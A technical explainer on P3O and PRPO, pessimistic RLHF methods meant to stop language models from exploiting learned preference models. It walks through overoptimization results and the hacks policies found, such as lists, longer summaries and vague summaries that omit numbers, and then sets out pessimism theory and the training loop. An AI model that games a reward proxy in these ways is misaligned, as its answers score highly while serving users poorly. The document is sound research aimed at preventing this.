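# Pessimistic preference optimization against reward hacking: the P3O and PRPO methods

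## Background: learned preferences and how policies exploit them

Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O) and Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO) are reinforcement learning methods for training language models on human preferences. They address reward hacking, also called overoptimization, in which a language model trained to score well under a learned model of human preferences gets high scores but gives poor answers. Both methods train the language model towards higher scores while training the preference model to rate the language model's answers as unfavourably as the human data allow.

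*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) introduced P3O and PRPO in March 2025. Dhawal Gupta was at UMass Amherst, Adam Fisch at Google DeepMind, and the other two authors, Christoph Dann and Alekh Agarwal, at Google Research. An earlier version, titled *P3O*, was a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced an unrelated method also called P3O.

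### From comparisons to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons. A person reads a prompt x and two responses and marks the better one, which gives a record (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Reinforcement learning then needs a judgement on every response the language model produces during training, and people cannot supply those in real time. So developers fit a model to the comparisons and use its judgements instead. RLHF matters a good deal in practice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites a 2022 result in which raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it.

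The fitting step is maximum likelihood. Let p(y, y') be the modelled probability that a person prefers y to y', with the prompt left out of the notation. Given the dataset D, the developers choose the p that minimizes

L(p; D) = −E[log p(y_w, y_l)],

which is the p that makes the recorded choices most probable. Most RLHF systems add an assumption about the form of p, the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Each response has a single score r(y), the reward, and

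p(y₁, y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when the gap is 1, and about 0.88 when the gap is 2.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model itself. Reinforcement learning calls it the policy, π, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that has already learned from example answers, and maximizes

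J(π, r) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The second term is the KL penalty, whose weight is β. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses sampled from the policy π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

Two methods for this training appear later as baselines. REINFORCE samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model, but still relies on the BTL assumption.

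### Preferences that no score can represent

A general preference model takes both responses as input and returns p(y, y'), without assuming that each response has a single score. Its only built-in constraint is p(y, y') = 1 − p(y', y). BTL models are a special case of general preference models.

Suppose three annotators rank three responses. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. To match these majorities, a reward score would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the dataset covers the three pairs equally, the best BTL fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair instead of the two-to-one majorities. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues,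 notes that psychologists have long disputed whether individuals hold cyclic preferences, but that a population can produce a cycle even if each person's ranking is consistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes another way cycles can arise, in which different attributes decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one pair and brevity in the next.

Once preferences can form cycles, "the response with the highest score" is no longer a well-defined goal. Munos and colleagues replace it with a game between two policies and look for a Nash policy, which no opponent beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy answers with A, B and C a third of the time each.

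### Overoptimization

Reward models and preference models both learn from a limited set of responses, and the data does not determine their output on responses unlike those. This is a problem because training moves the policy away from the kind of text that people compared and toward responses that score highly. The training signal does not distinguish good responses from those that score highly because of the model's errors.

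*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces three possible responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the learned reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature and scores the third response highest. This flaw is hard to notice in ordinary samples, because the third response appears only one time in fifty and the reward ranks the other two correctly. The policy that maximizes J multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the third response's reward is 0.1 higher than the first's, the third is about one-ninth as common as the first at β = 0.1, but six times as common at β = 0.02. Average acceptability starts at 0.74 and approaches 0.4 as β approaches zero.

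*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration on real language models. Human labels are too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model, then optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising during optimization, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) when they sampled n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-n), and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted coefficients. Larger proxy models and more comparisons both improved the gold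 scores. Proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks all responses correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour responses that optimization can reach.

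The problem persists with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold improvement they could reach grew only as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If this rate holds exactly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 40 percent. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow should grow no faster than log M. They selected and reweighted sampled responses rather than training policies, so the result describes how much improvement the data can support more than what happens in a training run.

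Wang and colleagues trained policies using a small model with half a billion parameters. They used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and GRPO, a later variant that compares responses within a group. Under both, the training reward and a separate held-out reward rose together at first, then diverged as the policy drifted. At PPO's best point, the held-out reward had improved by 1.20 and the training reward by 2.35. The two reward models may use different scales, so the size of that gap matters less than the later divergence. The held-out reward also comes from a reward model rather than from human judgments.

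### Why the KL penalty is a blunt remedy

The usual defence is the KL penalty. In the three-response example, a large enough β keeps the rare bad response rare, but the penalty uses no information about which response is bad. Suppose two kinds of response each make up 2 percent of the reference policy's output. Annotators have compared the first kind thousands of times and clearly like it, but they have never seen the second. Raising either kind to 20 percent, with everything else shrinking in proportion, produces the same KL divergence, about 0.30, even though the preference data support only the first change.

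Hence the dilemma that Gupta and colleagues describe. With a small β the policy overoptimizes, with a large one it hardly learns, and finding a value in between takes careful tuning. Gao and colleagues found that even the tuning bought little in their setting. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same with or without it, so the effect resembled stopping the run early. (They warn that this could be sensitive to hyperparameters.)

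The penalty can allow bad policies and rule out good ones. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that, because of statistical error, DPO and related methods can still favour a poor response that the data barely covers, even while the policy stays close to its starting point. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports high-quality policies at a large KL divergence, which a penalty would have excluded. Another problem is that the penalty measures distance from π_ref, but the compared responses may have come from a different sampling policy, π_data. A policy can then be close to π_ref and still far from anything that people judged.

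### What reward-model ensembles achieved

If distance is a poor proxy for uncertainty, one alternative is to estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and distrusting the scores on which they disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested this idea with 25 reward models per task and model size, from five separate pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models agreed with the human choice 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. The human comparisons used for training had not established which model was right about unusual responses.

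Combining five reward models into an ensemble improved best-of-n selection on the summarization task. Summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat those of the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90 percent with one whose members differed in pretraining.

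The ensemble still failed to prevent several hacks. On a task of writing helpful dialogue replies, about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data contained lists; after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and omitted numbers, since a vague summary is harder to get wrong. In each case, all the ensemble members gave the responses high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, disagreement among the trained models is too weak a test. The test should be whether any model could fit the human data and still give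 the response a low score, and five training runs may not produce such a model.

Ensembles of reward models do not reliably help either. In the 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best held-out improvement was 0.94 when averaging several reward models and 1.00 when subtracting a penalty for their disagreement, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO.

### The pessimism principle

The same difficulty arose earlier in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try new actions. RLHF with a fixed preference dataset is much the same, because the policy can generate new responses but nobody labels them.

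Suppose response A has an estimated quality of 0.70, give or take 0.30, and response B has 0.65, give or take 0.05. A rule that picks the response with the higher estimate chooses A. A pessimistic rule compares the lowest plausible values, 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, and chooses B.

This looks like mere caution, and it can be costly: if A's true quality is 0.90, the pessimist has given up at least 0.20. The argument for it rests on an asymmetry, which Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state as a bound. Let f be the true value of each option, f̂ its estimate, x* the best option and x̂ the option with the highest estimate. Then

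f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ inf over x of ([f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]) + sup over x of (f̂(x) − f(x)).

The left side is the loss from trusting the estimates. The first term on the right is small if the estimate does not badly understate the value of at least one good option. The last term is the largest overestimate anywhere, so it is small only if no option looks much better than it is. One bad overestimate among millions of candidates can ruin the choice. Underestimates do little harm as long as one good option escapes them, so pessimism accepts more of them to get rid of overestimates. Buckman and colleagues add that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them, so a policy that looks excellent on little evidence is probably bad. The same seems true of the space of possible texts.

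Buckman and colleagues also show that methods that keep a policy close to the one that produced the data, as the KL penalty does, are pessimistic. But these methods use a trivial measure of uncertainty that treats every departure from past behaviour as equally doubtful. They essentially imitate past behaviour with small deviations, and they are not guaranteed to find the best policy even with unlimited data. A method that tracks the actual uncertainty can move far from past behaviour where the evidence supports it.

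In RLHF with a reward model, pessimism means finding each policy's lowest score under any reward function consistent with the comparisons, then choosing the policy whose lowest score is highest. Responses unlike anything in the data tend to get low scores this way, so the policy avoids them. Pessimism is more complicated with a general preference model, which gives only the probability that a response beats an opposing response. The opponent may itself never have been compared, so Gupta and colleagues restrict which opponents count.

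## The pessimistic objective and its guarantee

### A game between two policies

Gupta and colleagues start from a game in which the policy π and an opponent π' answer the same prompt. Let p(π, π') be the average of p(y, y') when y comes from π and y' from π'. The payoff is

J(π, π', p) = p(π, π') − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π'‖π_ref).

The policy π tries to raise this number and π' tries to lower it, and each pays its own KL penalty. Swapping the two policies turns J into 1 − J, so neither side has an advantage, and the game has an equilibrium in which both sides use the same policy. This is the Nash policy:

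π_nash = argmax over π of [min over π' of J(π, π', p_mle)],

where p_mle is the preference model that best fits the data. Its payoff is at least 1/2 against every opponent. If β is positive, an opponent can still win more than half the time, but only by moving further from π_ref than the Nash policy does.

Because p_mle can be wrong about unfamiliar responses, Gupta and colleagues replace it with an uncertainty set,

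P = {p : L(p; D) ≤ L(p_mle; D) + c},

where L is the average log loss from the fitting step. With c = 0.01, for instance, a model belongs to P if the probability it gives the recorded choices is at most about 1 percent lower per comparison than under the best fit. The constant c has to be large enough for P to contain the true preference function, p*. Models in P roughly agree on the kinds of pairs that annotators compared often, but they can disagree completely about other pairs.

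The pessimistic version of the game takes the worst case over both the opponent and the model:

π_p-nash = argmax over π of [min over π' and over p in P of J(π, π', p)].

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed this objective for language models, with a slightly different uncertainty set. The preference model is always chosen to work against π, so the game is no longer symmetric and its value can fall below 1/2.

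### How pessimism can favour an untested response

Gupta and colleagues use an example with three responses to show what can go wrong. Annotators have compared y1 with y2 and established that y1 always wins, so p(y1, y2) = 1 for every p in P. They have never compared y3 with either, so P allows any value from 0 to 1 for p(y1, y3) and p(y2, y3). There is no KL penalty (β = 0). The table gives the win rate of three policies against each opponent, under the model in P that makes that win rate lowest.

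| Policy | Against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always y1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always y3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Half y1, half y3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

"Always y1" looks like the sensible choice, but the opponent can answer y3, and under some model in P y3 beats y1 every time. The even split between y1 and y3 has the best worst case of any policy. To see this, let π₁ and π₃ be the probabilities that a policy gives to y1 and y3. If the opponent answers y3 and p(y1, y3) = p(y2, y3) = 0, the policy gets something only when it answers y3 too, and its win rate is π₃/2. If the opponent answers y1 and p(y1, y3) = 1, the win rate is π₁/2. Since π₁ + π₃ is at most 1, the smaller of these rates is at most 1/4, and only the even split reaches it. (The published proof has a slip here: it sets the two preferences in the y3 case to 1 where the bound needs 0.)

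So a method meant to be cautious half the time gives a response that the data contain no information about. This happens because a response always ties with itself, so answering y3 is the only way to guarantee a nonzero win rate against an opponent that answers y3. The problem gets worse with more unknown responses. With nine instead of one, the same calculation spreads the policy evenly over y1 and the nine, so it gives the known good answer only 10 percent of the time and has a worst-case win rate of 1/20. For a language model, nearly all possible responses are unknown in this sense.

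Pessimism with a reward model avoids y3 because there is no opponent to hedge against. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a reward-based example of the benefit. One response is common in the data and has a known reward of 1/2. Two others are rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears among the n comparisons, so no method can reliably find the better one. χPO, a pessimistic method that adds a chi-squared divergence penalty to the KL penalty, still comes within about 1/√n of the common response's reward. DPO does not achieve a comparable result at any β. Pessimistic methods are usually expected to do about as well as a well-covered response, but the pessimistic Nash policy can fall short of this standard.

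### Restricting the opponent

As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues propose limiting the opponent to responses that are well represented in the data. In the table, this removes the column for y3. The worst case of "always y1" rises from 0 to 1/2, while that of the even split stays at 1/4, so the solution becomes "always y1". The policy may still answer y3, but it gains nothing by doing so because y3 loses to y1 in the worst case.

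Suppose people judged "always y1" against the unrestricted solution, and y1 truly beats y3 with probability γ. The unrestricted solution answers y1 half the time, which is a tie, and y3 the other half, so "always y1" wins with probability 1/4 + γ/2. Gupta and colleagues print 1/2 + γ/2, which would mean that the unrestricted solution never comes out ahead, but their convention that p(y, y) = 1/2 gives the lower figure. The unrestricted solution loses only if γ is above 1/2, and even at γ = 1 it wins a quarter of the time.

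The example therefore does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the unrestricted solution can be "arbitrarily dispreferred" to covered policies. The conclusion does hold if there are more unknown responses. With nine, "always y1" wins with probability 0.05 + 0.9γ. At γ = 1 this is 95 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of unknown responses grows.

The restriction also removes some protection. If γ is 0, "always y1" loses to y3 every time, whereas the unrestricted solution wins at least a quarter of the time against any opponent. That protection is small when there are many unknown responses, since the guaranteed win rate is already down to 1/20 with nine.

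### The covered policy set

Nobody can list the well-sampled responses of a language model one by one, so the restriction has to apply to policies. Gupta and colleagues define a covered policy set Π(π_data, C), where π_data is the sampling policy. For any two policies π and π' in the set, and any two models p₁ and p₂ in P,

E[(p₁(y, y') − p₂(y, y'))²] with y from π and y' from π'

must be at most C times the same average with both responses drawn from π_data. In other words, if two plausible models nearly agree on the kind of pairs that people judged, they must also nearly agree on pairs from covered policies. C is at least 1, so that π_data itself belongs to the set.

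A policy meets this condition if its likelihood ratio π(y)/π_data(y) is at most √C for every response y, because the ratio for a pair of responses is then at most √C·√C = C. With C = 4, no response may be more than twice as likely as it was under the sampling policy. If the data in the three-response example split evenly between y1 and y2, the policy that always answers y1 just meets the bound, and any policy that sometimes answers y3 violates it.

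A bound on the ratio is very strict for long texts. If each token of a 100-token response becomes 1 percent more likely, the whole response becomes 2.7 times as likely, which breaks the limit for C = 4. The general definition is more lenient because it counts only changes that reveal disagreement between plausible preference models. For example, if all the models are weighted sums of the same features, new responses can qualify as long as their features vary in roughly the same directions as those in the data.

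### The guarantee and its proof

The target of the whole method is the restricted pessimistic Nash policy:

π_rp-nash = argmax over π of [min over π' in Π(π_data, C) and over p in P of J(π, π', p)].

Lemma 3.2 of Gupta and colleagues gives its guarantee. For every covered policy π,

p*(π_rp-nash, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε),

where ε bounds the average gap |p₁ − p₂| between any two models in P, on pairs of responses from π_data. Up to an error term, people prefer this policy to any covered policy at least half the time.

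The proof compares worst-case win rates. Because P contains p*, the true win rate of π_rp-nash against any covered policy is at least its worst-case win rate. π_rp-nash maximizes this worst case, so it does at least as well in the worst case as the Nash policy of a game in which p* decides and both sides must use covered policies. By symmetry, that Nash policy has a true win rate of at least 1/2 against every covered opponent. Its worst-case win rate can be lower only by as much as some model in P differs from p* on these matches. Because both policies in each match are covered, this difference is at most √(C·E[(p − p*)²]), with the average taken over pairs from π_data.

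A squared gap between two probabilities is never larger than the gap itself, so this is at most √(Cε). Gupta and colleagues instead use the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, which introduces their factor of 2.

The proof also leaves out the KL terms, although the definition of π_rp-nash includes them. With these terms included, the same steps bound J instead of the win rate, and the guaranteed win rate drops by up to β·KL(π‖π_ref). A covered competitor that is far from the reference policy could then beat π_rp-nash by more than the lemma's bound.

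Even without that loss, the bound is useful only if plausible models agree closely. If C = 4 and they differ by one percentage point on average (ε = 0.01), the guaranteed win rate is only 0.10. With ε = 0.0001, it is 0.46. Dropping the avoidable factor of 2 raises these figures to 0.30 and 0.48. At C = 4, the published bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 1/64, or about 1.6 percentage points, and models trained on a modest number of noisy human choices could easily differ by more than that. The lemma is therefore more useful for identifying the right objective than for predicting how well a trained model will do.

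### Unilateral coverage

Earlier guarantees required data with much broader coverage. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the learner has only a fixed record of play. Their condition, unilateral coverage, requires the data to cover each player's Nash strategy against every strategy the other player could use. Their pessimistic method then approaches the Nash strategy, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n for n samples.

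They also prove that no weaker condition is enough in general. Their proof uses two games with two actions per player. The games have the same payoffs for three of the four action pairs, but the fourth has a payoff of 0 in one game and 1 in the other, which changes the equilibrium. The data contain only those three pairs, which include each game's equilibrium pair. But no algorithm can tell from any amount of such data which game is being played, so any algorithm ends up at least 0.25 away from equilibrium in one of the two.

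In the preference game, unilateral coverage means that the data must be sufficient to determine how the Nash policy compares with every possible response. No policy meets this condition in the three-response example, because nothing is known about y3. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) relaxes the condition so that not every deviation needs coverage, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the example fails the relaxed condition too.

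Ye and colleagues doubted that language models could meet such a condition. The error bound for their pessimistic method is proportional to √(coverage/n), where coverage reflects the least-covered opponent of the Nash policy. They cite an RLHF run in which the average likelihood ratio between the trained policy and its starting point exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between a Gemma model and the Gemma model that generated its training data.

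Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem with a weaker guarantee, which does not require the data to cover every opponent but applies only to matches against opponents that the data do cover. Under the simple ratio bound, a policy with likelihood ratios as large as those Ye and colleagues cite would need C to be about e⁵⁰. The lemma therefore mostly compares π_rp-nash with policies much closer to the data than the ones RLHF tends to produce.

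### Learning without pessimism

A more recent line of theory questions whether pessimism is needed at all when there is a KL penalty. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study the same kind of game with β above zero. Their method fits a payoff function to the data by least squares and computes the Nash policy of the fitted game, with no allowance for uncertainty. They prove that the error is at most of order

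(1/β + 1/β³)·C_uni/n,

leaving out a logarithmic factor. C_uni measures unilateral coverage, and the error is the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. Earlier pessimistic methods for these games, including that of Ye and colleagues, had bounds of order 1/√n. A hundred times more data cuts a 1/√n bound by a factor of ten and a 1/n bound by a factor of a hundred.

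The improvement comes from the KL penalty. With the penalty, the best reply to an opponent reweights π_ref by exp(payoff/β), as in RLHF with a reward, so a small error in the estimated payoffs changes the policy only slightly. Without it, a tiny error can switch the best reply from one response to another. The penalized objective is almost flat near the best reply, so a payoff error of size e lowers the objective by an amount proportional to e², which shrinks as 1/n. The standard pessimistic analysis bounds the loss in proportion to e, which shrinks only as 1/√n. The benefit shrinks as β gets smaller, because the factor 1/β + 1/β³ grows from 1,010 at β = 0.1 to about a million at β = 0.01.

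The theorem still assumes unilateral coverage. Whether this holds in the three-response example, with a KL penalty added, depends on the reference policy, because both players may use only responses that π_ref can produce. If π_ref never produces y3, neither player can, and the comparisons of y1 with y2 are enough. If π_ref gives y3 any probability, a player can switch to y3. C_uni is then infinite, because models with identical predictions on all the data give different predictions for the result, unless the form of the preference model means that the unknown comparisons can be inferred from the known ones. The second case is the realistic one, since language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The faster rate therefore does not apply to the situation that led Gupta and colleagues to restrict the opponent. Without pessimism, the policy also shifts towards y3 in that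 situation if the fitted model happens to rate y3 above y1 and y2.

Related results replace unilateral coverage with conditions on the reference policy. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had already proved a 1/n rate for general preferences without pessimism, provided that the data cover pairs of responses from π_ref. This condition is more plausible when annotators compare π_ref's own outputs, but the required number of comparisons grows roughly as e^(8/β). Before further factors for coverage and the number of candidate models, it is about 95,000 divided by the target error at β = 1, and more than 10³⁹ divided by the target error at β = 0.1.

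Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that checking unilateral coverage requires already knowing the Nash policy that one is trying to learn from the data. They instead require data on every match in which one player uses π_ref, whatever policy the other uses. A developer can check this condition, but the data still violate it because the comparisons with y3 are missing.

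These results also do not show that pessimism slows learning. For preferences that follow from a reward, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a pessimistic method also reaches the 1/n rate, with data that cover only the best policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes this kind of coverage as necessary and sufficient in reward-based problems with a KL penalty. The penalty produces the fast rate with or without pessimism, and the proof of Lemma 3.2 leaves the penalty out.

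## From the objective to P3O and PRPO

Nobody can compute the restricted pessimistic Nash policy directly for a language model, because that would require searching over every covered opponent and every preference model that fits the data. Even checking whether one opponent is covered means comparing all pairs of plausible models. Gupta and colleagues reach a trainable algorithm in four steps, most of which weaken the link to Lemma 3.2.

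### A penalty in place of the limit on the opponent

The first step drops the covered policy set. The opponent π' may now be any policy, but it pays for its distance from both π_ref and π_data:

(1 − α)·β·KL(π'‖π_ref) + α·β·KL(π'‖π_data),

where α lies between 0 and 1. Up to a constant, this equals a single penalty β·KL(π'‖m), where m is a geometric mixture of the two policies:

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−α) · π_data(y)^α.

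If π_data never produces a response and α is above zero, m never produces it either, and the opponent cannot use it. In the three-response example this removes y3, just as the hard limit did.

The penalty is much weaker against responses that are rare but not absent. With α = 0.1, if a response is ten billion times less likely under π_data than under π_ref, the mixture cuts its weight by only a factor of ten. The penalty also depends on β, because an opponent that always gives response y incurs a penalty of β·log(1/m(y)). At β = 10⁻⁵, the value in the language model runs, the penalty for a response with m(y) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 0.002, on a scale where win rates go from 0 to 1. The penalty would therefore hardly restrict the opponent if the game were solved exactly.

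Like the usual KL penalty, this one does not take the preference data into account. Gupta and colleagues accept that flaw here because the penalty applies to the opponent and affects the policy only through the win rate.

### The best opponent

For a fixed policy and preference model, the opponent that minimizes p(π, π') + β·KL(π'‖m) has an exact formula:

π'(y) ∝ m(y)·exp(−p(π, y)/β),

where p(π, y) is the policy's win rate against response y. This opponent starts from m and shifts towards responses that beat the policy. Substituting it into the objective leaves

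−β·log E_m[exp(−p(π, y)/β)].

For large β, this is close to the policy's average win rate against m. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest win rate against any response that m can produce. Equation 12 of the paper omits the leading β, although the proof in the appendix keeps it. The omission doesn't affect the final form of the objective, because the paper later rescales it.

This step is exact as long as the opponent can be any distribution, but the result is hard to train on. It contains the logarithm of an average, so a small batch gives a biased estimate. At β = 0.1, a response has about 148 times the weight of another if the win rate against it is 0.5 lower, so the estimate can depend on responses that a batch rarely contains.

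### A moving average as the opponent

The third step stops solving for the best opponent and uses a concrete one. For any opponent π',

−β·log E_m[exp(−p(π, y)/β)] ≤ p(π, π') + β·KL(π'‖m),

because the left side is the minimum of the right side over all opponents. (The paper's appendix subtracts the KL term where it should add it.) The win rate on the right needs only sampled responses. For π', Gupta and colleagues take a slow moving average of past policies, written π̄, and mix it geometrically with π_data. The KL term then depends on neither the current policy nor the preference model, so they drop it.

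The policy is supposed to maximize the left side of the inequality, but the right side is an upper bound, and raising it does not guarantee that the left side rises.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let m be uniform over two responses, let β be 0.1, and suppose that the policy beats them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. The best opponent gives the second response 99.3 percent of the time, and the true value is 0.469. A uniform opponent incurs no KL penalty, and the policy's average win rate against it is 0.65. A second policy that beats both responses with probability 0.6 has a true value of 0.6, leaving aside the policies' own KL penalties, so it is the better of the two. But it also scores 0.6 against the uniform opponent, which is below the first policy's 0.65, so training on that score would favor the first policy despite its weakness against the second response.

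A moving average may work better than an arbitrary opponent. Suppose the preference model is fixed, α is zero, and training converges so that the policy equals its average. The policy is then the best reply to itself, which gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y, π)/β). Since p(y, π) = 1 − p(π, y), this is the formula for the best opponent, and the bound is exact. However, training is not guaranteed to converge, and in P3O the preference model also changes.

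### A penalty in place of the uncertainty set

The last step replaces the set P with a penalty on the preference model. Instead of requiring the model to fit the human comparisons almost as well as p_mle does, Gupta and colleagues charge it for departing from p_mle on pairs of responses from π_data. The full objective is

J(π, p) = p(π, π_opp) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + λ·KL_data(p_mle‖p),

with π_opp ∝ π̄^(1−α)·π_data^α. Training raises J with respect to π and lowers it with respect to p. KL_data treats each preference as a weighted coin and averages the divergence between the two models' coins over data pairs. The paper prints a minus sign before λ, both in its equations and in its pseudocode. Taken literally, this would push the preference model away from p_mle, so the sign has to be a plus.

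A second invented example shows what λ does. Take one pair of responses whose preference the model can set independently of all the others, and let p_mle give the policy's response a 0.8 chance of winning. The model picks the value q that minimizes

q + k·KL(0.8‖q),

where k is λ times the pair's weight in the data, divided by its weight in the policy's matches against the opponent. For k = 10 the answer is 0.783, for k = 1 it is 0.553, and for k = 0.1 it is 0.078. If the pair never occurs in the data, k is zero and q falls to zero. So the model stays close to the human data on familiar matches and turns against the policy on unfamiliar ones. With λ = 32, the setting for the summarization runs, k reaches 0.1 when the pair is 320 times as common in the policy's matches as in the data.

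A real network cannot set the rating of each pair independently. Lowering the rating of one response also changes the ratings of similar ones, which may extend justified pessimism to them or make accurate ratings less accurate.

The penalty lacks two properties of the uncertainty set. The constant c was large enough for P to contain the true preferences, but no comparable rule exists for λ. The value of k also depends on proportions rather than counts, so a million human comparisons protect a familiar pair no better than a thousand unless someone raises λ. In addition, p_mle replaces the human choices, so its errors on data pairs carry over into training. This replacement does mean that the training run does not have to load the labelled comparisons.

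### The training loop

P3O initializes the policy and its moving average to π_ref, and the preference model to p_mle. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch of prompts, and for each one a response y from the policy and a response y' from the opponent.
2. Compute p(y, y') with the current preference model.
3. Change the policy to make responses with high win rates more likely, minus the KL penalty.
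4. Change the preference model to lower p(y, y') on these matches, while the λ penalty holds it near p_mle on data pairs.
5. Move the average a small step towards the new policy.

Four settings govern the loop.

| Setting | Role | At or near zero | At the other extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Share of π_data in the opponent | The opponent is the moving average alone | The opponent is π_data |
| β | KL penalty on the policy | The policy can move far from π_ref | The policy stays at π_ref |
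| λ | Penalty for leaving p_mle | The preference model can rate every match as a loss | The preference model keeps p_mle's judgements on data pairs |
| Averaging rate | Speed at which the opponent follows the policy | The opponent stays at π_ref | The opponent is the latest policy |

When α is zero, the averaging rate matters because the pessimism acts only while the policy is ahead of its average, for instance when it begins to produce a kind of response that its earlier versions did not. Once the average catches up, p(π, π̄) equals 1/2 under every preference model, because a policy always ties with itself. Changing the preference model can then no longer lower the policy's score, and only the pull towards p_mle remains. The preference model may keep the low ratings it learned while the policy was ahead, but the objective does not require it to. At the averaging rate used in the runs, 0.0025,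 about 37 percent of the average still comes from policies more than 400 steps old. A positive α keeps the opponent different from the policy permanently.

Equation 14 and the PRPO pseudocode apply the λ penalty to responses from π_data, but the P3O pseudocode applies it to responses from π_ref. This makes little difference when the two policies are similar. When they are not, the P3O pseudocode keeps the preference model close to p_mle's predictions on responses that nobody compared, which is where it should be able to differ from them.

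The P3O loop needs five models in memory: the policy, its moving average, π_ref, the current preference model and the frozen p_mle. If α is positive, it also needs π_data. REINFORCE with a KL penalty needs only the policy, π_ref and a reward model, and it trains one of these three, while P3O trains two models.

### Nash-EMA as P3O without pessimism

Freeze the preference model at p_mle and set α to zero, and the objective becomes p_mle(π, π̄) − β·KL(π‖π_ref). This is essentially Nash-EMA, which Munos and colleagues introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Their policy update multiplies the gradient of log π(y) by

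p(y, y') − 1/2 − τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where y' comes from a moving-average opponent and τ plays the part of β. Subtracting 1/2 reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Their full objective also contains the opponent's KL penalty, but they hold the opponent fixed during each update, so that term has no effect.

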